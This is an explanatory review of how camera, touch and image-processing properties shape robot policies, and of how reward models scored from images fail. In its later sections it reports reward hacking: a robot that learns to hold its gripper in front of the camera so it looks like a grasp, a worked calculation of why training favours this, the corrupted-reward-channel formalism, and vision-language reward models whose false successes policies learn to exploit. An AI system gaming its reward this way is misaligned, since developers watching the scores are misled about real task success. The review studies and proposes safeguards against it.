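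A second sensor can supply what the first one cannot record. In *ContactWorld*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained world models on 12 simulated tasks that involve a lot of contact. Average planning success was 20.7 per cent with a wrist camera, 22.0 with a front camera and 32.1 with three-dimensional points from a depth camera. Adding a map of the forces on the fingertips to the three-dimensional points raised the average to 36.1. The benefit depended on the task and on the form of the touch data. The force map raised success at removing a loose lid from 15.8 to 37.5 per cent, but success in a search for hidden objects fell from 9.0 to 8.0. Adding images or depth maps from the touch sensor to the three-dimensional points lowered the average slightly.

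The second sensor can also miss brief contacts if it samples too slowly. The *ContactWorld* demonstrations run at 10 steps per second, so a touch sensor read once per step would still miss four out of five 20-millisecond contacts. The force sensor in Wang and colleagues' simulated tests normally takes 100 readings per second, so it would take about two during each contact.

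## How spectral response and image processing shape behaviour

A colour camera reduces the spectrum of light at each point to three numbers, losing detail in wavelength much as it does in space and time. The image signal processor (ISP) then changes those numbers before a model receives them. Either step can change while the scene stays the same, so a model can come to depend on both.

### Three numbers for a whole spectrum

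Apart from gain and noise, the value that a camera records for colour channel k (red, green or blue) is

valueₖ = ∫ L(λ) × r(λ) × Sₖ(λ) dλ

L(λ) is the lamp's light at wavelength λ, and r(λ) is the fraction of it that the surface reflects. Sₖ(λ) is channel k's sensitivity, which combines the lens, the colour filter and the quantum efficiency. The lamp and the surface are part of the world state s, and the sensitivity curves are part of the sensor parameters φ.

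Metamerism occurs when two different spectra produce the same three values. Suppose the lamp emits equal light in four bands and two cups are painted with different paints, P and Q. The table lists how much of each band the paints reflect and how sensitive two cameras are to that band. Both cameras' blue channels respond only to the blue band, with a sensitivity of 1.

| | Blue | Green | Orange | Red |
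|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint P, reflectance | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Paint Q, reflectance | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Camera A, green channel | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Camera A, red channel | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Camera B, green channel | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Camera B, red channel | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Camera A's green value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.52 for cup P and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.52 for cup Q. Its red value is 0.75 and its blue value is 0.2 for both cups, so they have the same colour in its images. In camera B's images their colours differ, with green values of 0.51 for P and 0.41 for Q, and red values of 0.75 and 0.85. The match in camera A also depends on the lamp. If the lamp gave half as much orange light, camera A's green values would be 0.46 for P and 0.38 for Q.

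Every three-channel camera has matching pairs like this, because three sums cannot determine four or more unknown reflectances. Two cameras agree on every match only if the sensitivity curves of each are weighted sums of the other's. Otherwise, no pixel-by-pixel conversion can turn camera A's picture into camera B's. Camera A gives both cups the same values, so the converted picture would too, but camera B gives them different values.

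In practice, engineers use an approximate conversion. In *LEGS*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed one to train a humanoid robot on simulated images, because they reconstructed the background from a phone video and the robot had a different camera. They photographed a chart of 24 coloured patches with both cameras and calculated the 3 × 3 matrix M that minimises ‖D − FM‖², where F holds the phone's values and D the robot camera's. The nine entries of M usually can't fit all 72 measured values exactly. M is the best overall fit for those patches under that lamp, so a paint with an unusual spectrum may convert badly.

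Cui, Yang and Harada (2025) explain in *RAW-Adapter* that an ISP contains a similar matrix, which depends on the camera model. They add that vision models are often trained on images from one sensor and used with another.

Suppose the robot must put cup P in the tray and leave cup Q on the table. A policy trained with camera B can tell the cups apart by colour. If a technician replaces camera B with camera A, the colour difference disappears under the original lamp, and neither a record of the new camera's sensitivity curves nor more training images can restore it. Replacing camera A with camera B does less harm because a policy trained with camera A must already rely on something else, such as the cups' shapes. However, both cups' colours will now differ from those in its training images.

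A channel's sensitivity can also extend beyond visible light, as the television remote showed. Suppose each of camera A's channels has a sensitivity of 0.3 to a near-infrared band, and a black fabric reflects 5 per cent of visible light but 60 per cent of infrared. Under a lamp equally bright in all five bands, the fabric's green value is 0.06 from visible light plus 0.18 from infrared, four times what it would be from visible light alone. Under an LED lamp, which emits almost no infrared, the extra brightness disappears. Most colour cameras have a filter that blocks infrared, but without one, the fabric's apparent shade would depend on the lamp.

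Many depth cameras emit infrared light and measure what returns. A very dark surface may return too little light to measure, while clear glass may let the light through, so the camera measures the distance to whatever is behind it. The robot experiments below used only colour images, so they do not test these effects.

### The same scene with different processing

*RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how robot policies respond when only the image processing changes. The study varied five factors one at a time: exposure, sensor noise, colour, tone (how contrast is spread between shadows and highlights) and bit depth. It tested four VLAs (π0, π0.5, Qwen3-PI and Qwen3-OFT) and two WAMs (WM4A-Cosmos and WM4A-Wan) on the 40 simulated tasks of LIBERO. It also tested Qwen3-OFT and another WAM, FastWAM, on 13 simulated two-armed tasks from RoboTwin 2.0.

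The researchers simulated the raw images in these tests by taking finished colour images from the simulator and reversing a standard ISP's tone curve, display encoding and colour gains. They then changed one factor and turned the result back into a colour image. The simulated raw images have no Bayer mosaic and no real camera's spectral response. The colour tests could therefore shift each pixel's three values, but they could not separate two paints that match in the original image, as a new sensor might.

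Exposure had the largest effect. The table gives success rates on LIBERO in per cent, with each policy's usual rate in the second column.

| Policy | Unchanged | 64× darker | 16× darker | 2× darker | 2× brighter | 4× brighter | 8× brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | 97 | 32 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 94 | 34 |
| π0 (VLA) | 92 | 47 | 90 | 91 | 92 | 86 | 52 |
| Qwen3-PI (VLA) | 98 | 1 | 43 | 97 | 97 | 87 | 14 |
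| Qwen3-OFT (VLA) | 98 | 0 | 6 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| WM4A-Cosmos (WAM) | 91 | 0 | 67 | 87 | 84 | 62 | 1 |
| WM4A-Wan (WAM) | 94 | 0 | 26 | 31 | 36 | 12 | 1 |

Every policy failed in most attempts at 64 times darker, and all but π0 did at 8 times brighter. Between those extremes, the policies differed greatly in how much change they tolerated. π0.5 stayed within 4 percentage points of its usual success rate from 16 times darker to 4 times brighter, then lost 59 points when the brightness doubled again. WM4A-Cosmos lost 7 points at twice the usual brightness. Success rates fell first on long tasks. At 4 times brighter, π0.5 still succeeded in about 98 per cent of attempts on LIBERO's three sets of shorter tasks, but its rate on the long tasks fell from 93 to 80 per cent.

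A policy might fail on a dark image because the image has lost information, or because the policy depends on a particular brightness. Another of the study's tests helps to separate these explanations. With images 128 times darker, π0.5 failed every attempt. When software restored the brightness of the same raw values before the ISP processed them, π0.5 succeeded in 95.8 per cent of attempts. The darkened values had at most nine distinct levels in each colour channel, which was enough for the task. The failures at this darkness therefore came mainly from the sensor assumption that images are roughly as bright as the training images. Restoring the brightness after the ISP had processed the dark values raised success to only 16.9 per cent, so the order of the steps also matters.

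Overexposure changes colour as well as brightness, because the channels do not all saturate at once. In *ILLRAW*, a study of object detection, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note that green values in raw images are typically higher than the others. In bright areas, the green channel can saturate while the red channel still shows an object's outline. This shifts the ratio between the channels and so changes the colour the policy receives.

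Varied lighting seems to widen the range of brightness a model can handle. RoboTwin 2.0 has an Easy version and a Hard version, which adds random lighting, clutter and textures. Doubling the brightness lowered FastWAM's success rate from 95.4 to 67.4 per cent in the Easy version, but only from 94.9 to 93.5 per cent in the Hard version.

### Colour, noise, tone and bit depth

Liu and colleagues changed colour in two ways. A tint moved the whole image towards one colour, as a wrong estimate of the lamp's colour would. A hue change rotated every colour by the same angle and made it about five times as vivid. They applied each change in eight directions and at two strengths. These changes are larger than most real differences between cameras. The table gives average success on LIBERO in per cent, and its last column shows the effect of reducing the finished image to 64 levels per channel.

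| Policy | Unchanged | Tinted | Hues changed | 64 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | 97 | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| π0 (VLA) | 92 | 92 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-PI (VLA) | 98 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-OFT (VLA) | 98 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
| WM4A-Cosmos (WAM) | 91 | 53 | 41 | 89 |
| WM4A-Wan (WAM) | 94 | 8 | 9 | 29 |

The two WAMs did much worse with some tints than with others. WM4A-Cosmos succeeded 90 per cent of the time with the best of the weaker tints and almost never with the worst. Liu and colleagues describe this as a preference for warmer images. They attribute the steadiness of π0, π0.5 and Qwen3-PI to training on altered images, and suggest that WAMs depend more on exact pixel values because they are built on video-generation models.

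FastWAM shows that a WAM need not be this sensitive. On RoboTwin 2.0, its success rate stayed between 92.8 and 96.2 per cent with every tint, about the same as without one. With hue changes, it fell as low as 76.3 per cent. The paper's summary reverses these results, describing the policies as stable under hue changes but biased by tints.

The VLAs also appear to differ sharply from one another. Qwen3-PI kept about 97 per cent success when the colours changed, while Qwen3-OFT fell from 98 to about 15 per cent. Qwen3-OFT's drop is not specific to colour, because it fell to about the same level after almost any change to the image, including changes that are hard to see. It succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts with 128 levels per channel and in 17 per cent with 64 levels.

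A fault in some of the test runs, perhaps in how the software prepared the images, would fit Qwen3-OFT's results better than a need for exact pixel values, although the paper does not discuss such a fault. After software restored the brightness of raw images that were 32 times too dark, the policy scored 16 per cent, but it scored 96 per cent after the same correction to images that were 128 times too dark and had lost more detail. With a learned ISP, it scored 97 per cent in the study's main benchmark, which adds noise and varies the exposure slightly even in normal light. On RoboTwin 2.0, tints made little difference to it. A policy that needed exact pixel values should have failed in these last three tests too.

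WM4A-Wan's results raise the same doubt, since its success rate fell from 94 to 33 per cent with 128 levels per channel. The exposure tests give better evidence that VLAs differ. When images were 16 times darker, π0.5 succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts and Qwen3-PI in 43 per cent. Both gave plausible results in the other tests.

For the noise test, the researchers darkened the raw values, added noise and then restored the brightness. At fourfold darkening, the noise on a mid-grey surface is about 12 per cent of the signal by the study's formula, close to the figure for the tray's shadow in the earlier example. π0.5 still succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts, but WM4A-Cosmos fell to 56 per cent. At 32-fold darkening, the noise is about 62 per cent of the signal, and π0.5 fell to 10 per cent. LIBERO's standard images contain no sensor noise, so fine-tuning on them did little to train policies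 to ignore it.

Changing the tone affected success rates mainly at the extreme settings. With the flattest setting, π0.5 succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts, Qwen3-PI in 22 per cent and WM4A-Cosmos in 1 per cent. Moderate changes barely lowered the π policies' success rates.

Bit depth had the smallest effect overall. With 8 levels per channel, π0.5 and Qwen3-PI succeeded in more than 95 per cent of attempts, and with 4 levels they succeeded in 92 and 82 per cent. WM4A-Cosmos fell to 68 per cent with 8 levels and 17 per cent with 4. Setting aside the doubtful results for Qwen3-OFT and WM4A-Wan, these figures suggest that the 256 levels per channel in an ordinary image are more than enough for tasks like LIBERO's.

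### Correcting the image before it reaches the policy

Liu and colleagues built an adaptive ISP, also called RawVLA, that adjusts the images and leaves the policy unchanged. A small network takes brightness and colour statistics from recent raw frames and sets the exposure, white balance, colour matrix and tone curve. Its training loss includes the unchanged policy's error in predicting the demonstrated actions. Two other terms penalise images whose average brightness differs from 0.48 on a scale of 0 to 1, and images whose colours fall outside the simulator's usual range.

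The researchers tested it on LIBERO at five light levels, from extreme darkness to extreme overexposure. Averaged over π0, π0.5 and Qwen3-OFT, success rose from 43.0 per cent with a fixed ISP to 68.8 per cent. The gain came from the difficult light levels. For π0.5, success rose from 59.6 to 89.2 per cent in low light but fell from 96.8 to 96.1 per cent in normal light.

Much of the benefit came from making the images resemble the training images. In a smaller test with Qwen3-OFT, the brightness and colour terms alone gave 49.9 per cent success, the action error alone gave 34.3, and all three together gave 51.3. On RoboTwin 2.0 with π0.5, the corresponding figures were 47.9, 33.7 and 57.1 per cent, so the action error added more there. The policy still relies on its assumption about brightness, which the adaptive ISP satisfies by adjusting the images, and each policy needs its own trained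 ISP.

The method hardly helped the WAMs. WM4A-Wan's average success rose from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, and WM4A-Cosmos's from 17.5 to 17.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that an image can become clearer and still be a poor match for the video model. They also point out that the training signal must pass through the video model's image encoder, which may weaken it.

Giving models raw images would avoid the ISP, but those images would be a poor fit for models pretrained on finished colour images. Cui and colleagues found that object detectors trained on raw images can perform far worse without such pretraining.

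RawVLA's real-robot test used raw images captured by three industrial cameras. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 909 demonstrations in normal light and ran 50 attempts at each of four two-armed tasks. In normal light, success was 76.5 per cent with the fixed ISP and 75.0 per cent with RawVLA. In low light, RawVLA succeeded in 66.5 per cent of attempts, while all 200 attempts with the fixed ISP failed because its images were almost black and the arms did not start moving. The fixed ISP's failures cannot be an artefact of simulated raw data, since the test used none.

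### When the camera adjusts itself

Many cheap cameras set their own exposure, which makes a test of room lighting hard to interpret. Until pixels saturate,

raw brightness ∝ room light × exposure time × gain

An automatic camera keeps the image near a target brightness by changing the exposure time or the gain. If the room light falls to a tenth of its original level and the camera increases the product of exposure time and gain tenfold, the average brightness stays the same. A policy that fails on dark images and a policy that tolerates them can then get the same score.

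Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, trained four policies (ACT, SmolVLA, Diffusion Policy and π0.5) for a low-cost robot arm on the same 50 demonstrations. The robot had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Each policy made ten attempts in normal light and ten in low light, from the same ten starting positions. The average light at the workspace fell from 519 to 45 lux, but the front camera's images became only 3 per cent darker and the wrist camera's 19 per cent. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light.

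Both cameras used automatic exposure and white balance, which Cowling considers the most likely reason the images changed so little. The test could also have missed a moderate effect, since the 95 per cent interval for the change in success runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19. Cowling estimates a 19 per cent probability that the true loss is at least 10 points and a 2.4 per cent probability that it is at least 20.

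The experiment had no runs with the exposure locked at its training value, so the role of automatic exposure is an inference from the settings and the recorded images. With a locked exposure, an 11.5-fold drop in light would have made the raw values 11.5 times smaller. In Liu and colleagues' simulated tests, π0.5 succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts with images both 8 and 16 times darker, while Qwen3-PI fell from 84 per cent at the first level to 43 per cent at the second. π0.5 might therefore have worked with the darker images, at least if noise did not interfere, but these results are weak evidence about Cowling's other three policies.

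A camera can compensate for low light by lengthening its exposure, which increases motion blur, or by raising its gain, which leaves the image noisier. If a camera lengthened its exposure from 3 to 33 milliseconds, a gripper moving at 0.3 metres per second would leave a smear 10 millimetres long instead of 1. If it raised the gain instead, the bright pixel in the earlier example would collect 130 electrons rather than 1,500, and its noise would rise from 2.6 to 8.8 per cent of the signal. Cowling found no sign of added blur in the recordings but could not measure the noise, because video compression had removed too much fine grain.

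Cowling had matched the normal-light tests to the demonstrations in lux, but the front camera's images were still warmer and 47 per cent more saturated than in training. The low-light images were closer in colour to the training images. The low-light tests also ran on a different day and used screened daylight instead of lamps and unscreened daylight, so brightness was not the only difference between the two conditions.

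Automatic exposure can also help create a hidden assumption that images will be about as bright as those in training. If the camera keeps every demonstration near the same brightness, the policy has no dark images to learn from. This gap in training shows up when the camera reaches its longest exposure and highest gain, or when someone installs a camera with fixed settings. In RawVLA's real-robot test, where the fixed ISP did not compensate for low light, success fell from 76.5 per cent to zero. That result does not conflict with Cowling's, because Cowling's policies never received images nearly as dark.

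Kim and colleagues changed the camera's settings instead of the room. Their colour matrix works only if the camera processes images consistently, so they fixed the exposure at 10 milliseconds and the white balance at 3,000 kelvin. In their hardest task, a humanoid robot had to pick up an orange, carry it to a low table and squat to put it on a plate. Three policies trained on calibrated simulated images succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts with the fixed settings and 18 of 60 with automatic exposure and white balance.

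A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41), and an approximate 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 9. The policies still succeeded on some trials with automatic settings, but the test is too small to rule out a substantial loss. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that policies trained with fixed camera settings are sensitive to lighting outside the range of the original scan. Automatic exposure might reduce that sensitivity, but it would also shift the camera's colours away from those they had matched the training images to.

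## How reward models score what the sensor shows

A policy that relies on a sensor property usually fails when that property changes, but a reward model can cause problems even when the sensor stays the same. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that only looks right on camera.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports an early case in which a simulated robot was trained to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to a grasp. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to behave in ways the model scored highly. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge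 depth.

### Why better scoring cannot fix a blocked view

Let s₁ be the state in which the gripper holds the cup, and s₂ the state in which it only hangs in front of the cup. If the camera produces the same image of both, then h(s₁, φ) = h(s₂, φ), and any reward R computed from the image must satisfy

R(h(s₁, φ)) = R(h(s₂, φ))

It makes no difference whether R is a person, a small network or the largest model available, and more labelled images don't help. Sensor noise makes individual images differ at random, but the average scores stay equal. The white lines helped because they changed the image in a way that made depth easier to judge.

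Suppose that the arm succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts at a real grasp. When it tries to block the view instead, it produces the same image 95 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for that image and 0 for any other. If the policy blocks the view in a fraction b of its attempts,

average reward = 0.60 × (1 − b) + 0.95 × b = 0.60 + 0.35b

true success = 0.60 × (1 − b)

Every increase in b raises the reward, so training favours blocking. At b = 1 the average reward is 0.95, but the robot never grasps anything. A developer who watched only the reward would think the robot was improving. Practice at real grasping would reverse this only if it raised the success rate above 95 per cent.

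Changing the scores doesn't help either. If an image of an apparent grasp scores v and every other image scores u, an attempt at a real grasp scores 0.60v + 0.40u on average, and an attempt at blocking scores 0.95v + 0.05u. The difference is 0.35 × (v − u), so blocking scores higher whenever v is greater than u. If the developer sets v below u, the policy learns to avoid anything that looks like a grasp, including real ones.

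A score that was right when the developers trained the reward model can also become wrong as the policy changes. If the view was blocked in 5 per cent of the labelled attempts, about 92 per cent of the images that looked like a grasp showed a real one, and 0.92 was the correct score. Once the policy blocks the view in 90 per cent of its attempts, only 7 per cent of those images show a real grasp, but a fixed reward model still gives them 0.92.

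### What a second camera changes

A developer could add a second camera at the side of the table. Suppose that when the gripper blocks the first camera, the side view also appears to show a grasp in 10 per cent of cases, and that the gripper's fingers hide the cup from the side camera in 10 per cent of real grasps. The average reward then depends on how the developer combines the two views.

| Reward | Attempt at a real grasp | Attempt at blocking |
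|---|---|---|
| First camera only | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Average of both cameras | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1 only if both cameras show a grasp | 0.54 | 0.10 |

With either way of using both cameras, real grasping now earns more reward than blocking the view, but the table assumes an arm that already succeeds 60 per cent of the time. With the averaged reward, blocking earns more until real grasps succeed more than 55 per cent of the time. With the stricter rule, the threshold is 11 per cent, which an arm that starts with random movements may take a while to reach. It could learn to block the view first and then have to unlearn it.

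A reward model that receives both images learns from its training videos how to combine them. If the two views rarely disagree in those videos, they provide little evidence about which view is more reliable when they do. The second camera also needs a different blind spot, because the gripper would hide the cup from both cameras if they were mounted side by side.

### A general model of wrong rewards

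*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this kind of problem mathematically. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits under the shower, so the robot gets the maximum reward for as long as it stands there.

They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. A corrupt reward Markov decision process adds a corruption function C, which can differ from state to state. The agent receives only the observed reward:

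R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C_s leaves the reward of 1 unchanged for a real grasp but changes 0 to 1 for a blocked view. This error is systematic because the agent receives the same wrong reward every time it visits that state. Regret measures performance as the true reward an agent loses compared with the optimal policy for the actual environment.

Without any limit on the corruption function C, no agent can do well in general. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair each environment with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function cancels the change. The agent receives identical observations in both, so it acts identically, and the more true reward it collects in one, the less it collects in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. The robot in the shower has as much reason to suspect the reward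 for baking a cake as the reward it receives in the shower.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail badly even under assumptions that make the problem easier: only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and most states have a fairly high true reward. It can fail because it seeks the highest observed reward, which may come from a corrupt state. In a constructed example with n possibly corrupt states, the worst-case loss approaches 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 for 100 states.

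An agent that allows for corruption and maximises the expected true reward has the same worst case. It gets only one reward value for each state and has nothing to compare that value with. After exploring, it settles on the state whose observed value seems most promising, and that state may be corrupt. These agents therefore have no general guarantee, though the result does not show that they usually fail.

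The agent in this model always observes its true state, and only the reward is wrong. A robot's situation is harder in one respect, because it must also infer the state from sensors. A movement that blocks the camera's view produces different joint angles from a real grasp. A reward model that receives only the image cannot distinguish the two, but the policy also receives the joint angles, so it can learn to repeat the blocking movement.

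### What richer data and randomness can repair

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, which is where the corruption acts. Everitt and colleagues show that reports from other states can solve this problem. If at most q states produce false reports, the agent can learn a state's true reward from a report by at least one state known to be safe, or from reports by more than 2q different states, since most of those reports must be true. For example, if one report may be false, the agent needs three, because it could not tell which of two conflicting reports was wrong.

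For the cup and the tray, a safe place could be a fixed pose with the arm out of the camera's view. The robot would finish the task, move to that pose and only then receive its score, from an image in which the gripper hides nothing. Alternatively, a person could carefully inspect the result after the attempt. Neither method would reveal a hard knock during the attempt that left nothing out of place.

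The majority rule fails if more than q reports are false. If three cameras are on the same side of the table, the gripper might hide the cup from all of them, and then the majority would be wrong. A developer therefore has to work out from the layout how many views can fail together.

Where richer data are unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest weakening the optimisation. Their agent explores, lists all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and picks one at random instead of the best. This method, called quantilisation, works when true high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the average loss is at most

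1 − (1 − √(q / number of states))²

If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, that is about 0.06. With 1 per cent it is 0.19, and with 10 per cent it is 0.53.

The blocked view shows the limits of this method. With a threshold of 0.5, both behaviours in the first example qualify. Choosing between them at random gives a true success rate of 30 per cent, above zero but half the rate for grasping alone. If there were nine ways of blocking the view for every way of grasping, the rate would be 6 per cent. With a threshold of 0.7, only blocking the view would qualify.

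The kind of randomness also matters. Many learning algorithms occasionally take a random action, but if most actions lead to the corrupt state, random ones usually do too. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of quantilisation for tasks in which the agent cannot stay in a good state, but they consider it impractical because it needs too much data and computation.

### How current reward models go wrong

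Reward models now often replace the human judges used in 2017. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested several as the only source of reward for robots that started with random actions. Their own model, SOLE-R1, receives video frames and an instruction, writes out what has changed and estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100. They compared it with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on 40 tasks in simulators and on a real table. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50 per cent on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1's rewards and on 7 with GPT-5's.

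Schroeder and colleagues also compared the progress scores from each model with the robot's actual progress. When training failed with GPT-5 or the Gemini models, the scores were usually high despite low true success, as in the blocked-view example. When training failed with SOLE-R1, the scores were usually low too. They correctly reflected the lack of success, but the rewards were too flat or too noisy for the robot to learn from.

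To find out why, they reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure one main cause. The table shows the percentage of each model's failures due to each cause.

| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated success | 9 | 42 | 38 | 35 |
| Missed contact or change of state | 34 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| Object's state unclear in the available views | 29 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
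| Appearance mistaken for progress | 15 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Other | 13 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

"Hallucinated success" means the model reported success that the images contradicted. Some models treated an object hidden behind the gripper as lifted, or a gripper near an object as holding it. Policies then learned to produce these arrangements. SOLE-R1's most common problem was that it missed brief events, such as a first contact or a latch coming loose. Some of these are barely visible in a colour image, and others can fall between the frames the model receives.

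These are shares of each model's failures, so they do not show that SOLE-R1 misses more contacts than GPT-5. A model that rarely hallucinates will have larger shares in the other rows. The shares do suggest that the two models tend to fail for different reasons. Missed events and unclear views, which the sensor may partly cause, account for 63 per cent of SOLE-R1's failures and 25 per cent of GPT-5's.

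Lee and colleagues measured errors on existing recordings by having 22 models score the 2,831 human-checked videos in RoboReward's test set. Their own RoboReward 8B was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91.

Some of the mistakes were obvious. In one video, the gripper missed a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored the attempt 5 out of 5. When prompted for a description, the model generated one in which the fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box. In another video, the drawer opened, but the model scored the attempt 2. It also gave a 5 to an attempt to put a toy monkey on a towel, although the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel at the end. The paper calls the monkey "obviously hovering" in one place and the final frame ambiguous in another, so the camera may have contributed to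 that error.

Errors of this size matter in training. Lee and colleagues used three sources of reward to improve a real robot arm's policy on two tasks, then ran 20 trials of each.

| Source of reward | Moving the monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

### Would an ideal judge make the same mistake?

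A closed drawer that scores 5 and a blocked view that scores 1 are different kinds of error. A careful person watching the same video would notice that the drawer was shut. If two states give identical images, nobody could tell them apart. To separate the two kinds, let r be 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure, let o be everything that the reward model receives, and let p(o) be the true probability of success given o. The average squared error of a score R(o) is then

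E[(R(o) − r)²] = E[p(o) × (1 − p(o))] + E[(R(o) − p(o))²]

The first term is error due to the sensor. Even an ideal judge, who always gives p(o), would have it, and only different or additional readings can reduce it. The second term is error of judgement, which a better model or better training data could remove.

Suppose the policy blocks the view in half of its attempts. Then only 39 per cent of the images that look like a grasp show a real one. A reward model that gives every such image a score of 1 has an average squared error of 0.61 on them, of which 0.24 is forced and 0.37 is error of judgement. Removing the error of judgement would lower the score to 0.39, but, as calculated earlier, blocking would still get more reward than grasping.

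The test by Lee and colleagues mostly measures how well models judge what is visible. An automatic check rejected videos that did not show the details needed to judge success, and a person then confirmed that each remaining video justified its label. A careful viewer could therefore avoid most of the models' errors on this test, and newer models may well avoid them too. But because the test excludes unclear videos, it leaves out the situations that a policy could exploit however good the reward model is.

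*Robo-Dopamine* compares the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model when it is given one view and when it is given several. The test used recordings of 60 real attempts at each of three tasks (stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk), with equal numbers of successes, partial successes and failures. The model classified 151 of the 180 attempts (83.9 per cent) correctly from a single view and 167 (92.8 per cent) from several. If the two results are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 15 percentage points.

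The paper attributes the gain to occlusion, such as a hand covering the block during stacking. A separate test, which checks whether predicted progress follows the order of the frames, also suggests that the extra views helped. The version with several views scored higher on robot and simulator recordings, but the two versions scored the same on first-person videos of people, probably because those videos have only one view.

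Occlusion explains the paper's other comparison less convincingly. Two older reward models, GVL and VLAC, classified fewer than 40 per cent of the attempts correctly. *Robo-Dopamine* attributes their low scores mainly to their reliance on a single view, but its own model reached 83.9 per cent with a single view, so most of the gap between it and the older models must have another cause.

Even the 9-point gain may not all come from a reduction in forced error. A second view may reveal a block that the first one hid, or it may make obvious what an ideal judge could have worked out from the first. To separate these effects, someone would have to show the single-view videos to careful human judges and count the attempts that they also misjudged.

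The training method in *Robo-Dopamine* shows how a sensor error can survive a mathematical guarantee. The robot receives a reward of 1 for finishing the task, plus small rewards along the way:

reward = (1 if finished, otherwise 0) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is the estimated progress in each state, s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is slightly below 1. The small rewards add up to a constant over a whole attempt, so they do not change which policy is best. However, the robot counts the task as finished when Φ, which is estimated from images, reaches 0.95. If blocking every camera's view pushed Φ above 0.95, blocking would be the best policy, and the small rewards would not change that.

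As an optional safeguard, the method estimates progress twice, once against the starting image and once against an image of the goal, and discounts the result when the two estimates disagree. The estimates tend to diverge on unfamiliar images, so the safeguard can catch those, but not a failure whose images match those of a real success. Such failures were evidently not a serious problem on the paper's eight real tasks, since the trained policies succeeded in 95.2 per cent of attempts.

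### Failures that joint data or a camera can reveal

A different kind of sensor can also reduce the forced error. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) asked how many false successes (failed attempts that the robot had recorded as successful) a detector could find from joint data or from a camera. A simulated two-armed robot tried to pass a cube from one arm to the other or put a peg into a socket. Random changes in the objects' position and friction made some attempts fail. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that had passed a simple success check based on joint data. According to the simulator's record, 238 of the cube attempts and 159 of the peg attempts had actually failed.

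One detector used the speeds of the arm joints over the whole attempt. The other used only the object's position and size in the final image. On attempts held back for testing, they found these shares of the false successes:

| Task | From joint speeds | From the final image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting the peg | 65% | 94% |

The joint detector also rejected 19 per cent of successful peg insertions. An almost-inserted peg leaves the arms in nearly the same position as an inserted one, so a camera plausibly helps more with this task.

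Bedi treats the joint results as upper bounds because the simulated sensors had no noise. In the first 100 steps of the cube task, the average joint-speed measure differed by only about 0.1 per cent between real and false successes, which the noise of real encoders could easily hide. Bedi attributes the cube result to the load the arm carries. But if the arm had not yet picked up the cube in those first steps, the difference must have come from something else, such as the altered starting position that the robot's program adapted to, and the detector had partly learned how the experiment produced its failures.

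The camera results are probably optimistic too. The simulated images had no noise, and the detector located the object by its colour. The study does not test a policy that has learned to hide the object from the camera, and a blocked view would remove the information the detector uses.

### Missing failures or missing senses

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models for robots are unreliable mainly because they have learned from too few failures. Developers often discard recordings of failed attempts. A model trained on the remaining recordings can learn to treat a gripper moving towards its goal as progress, without learning what a failed attempt looks like.

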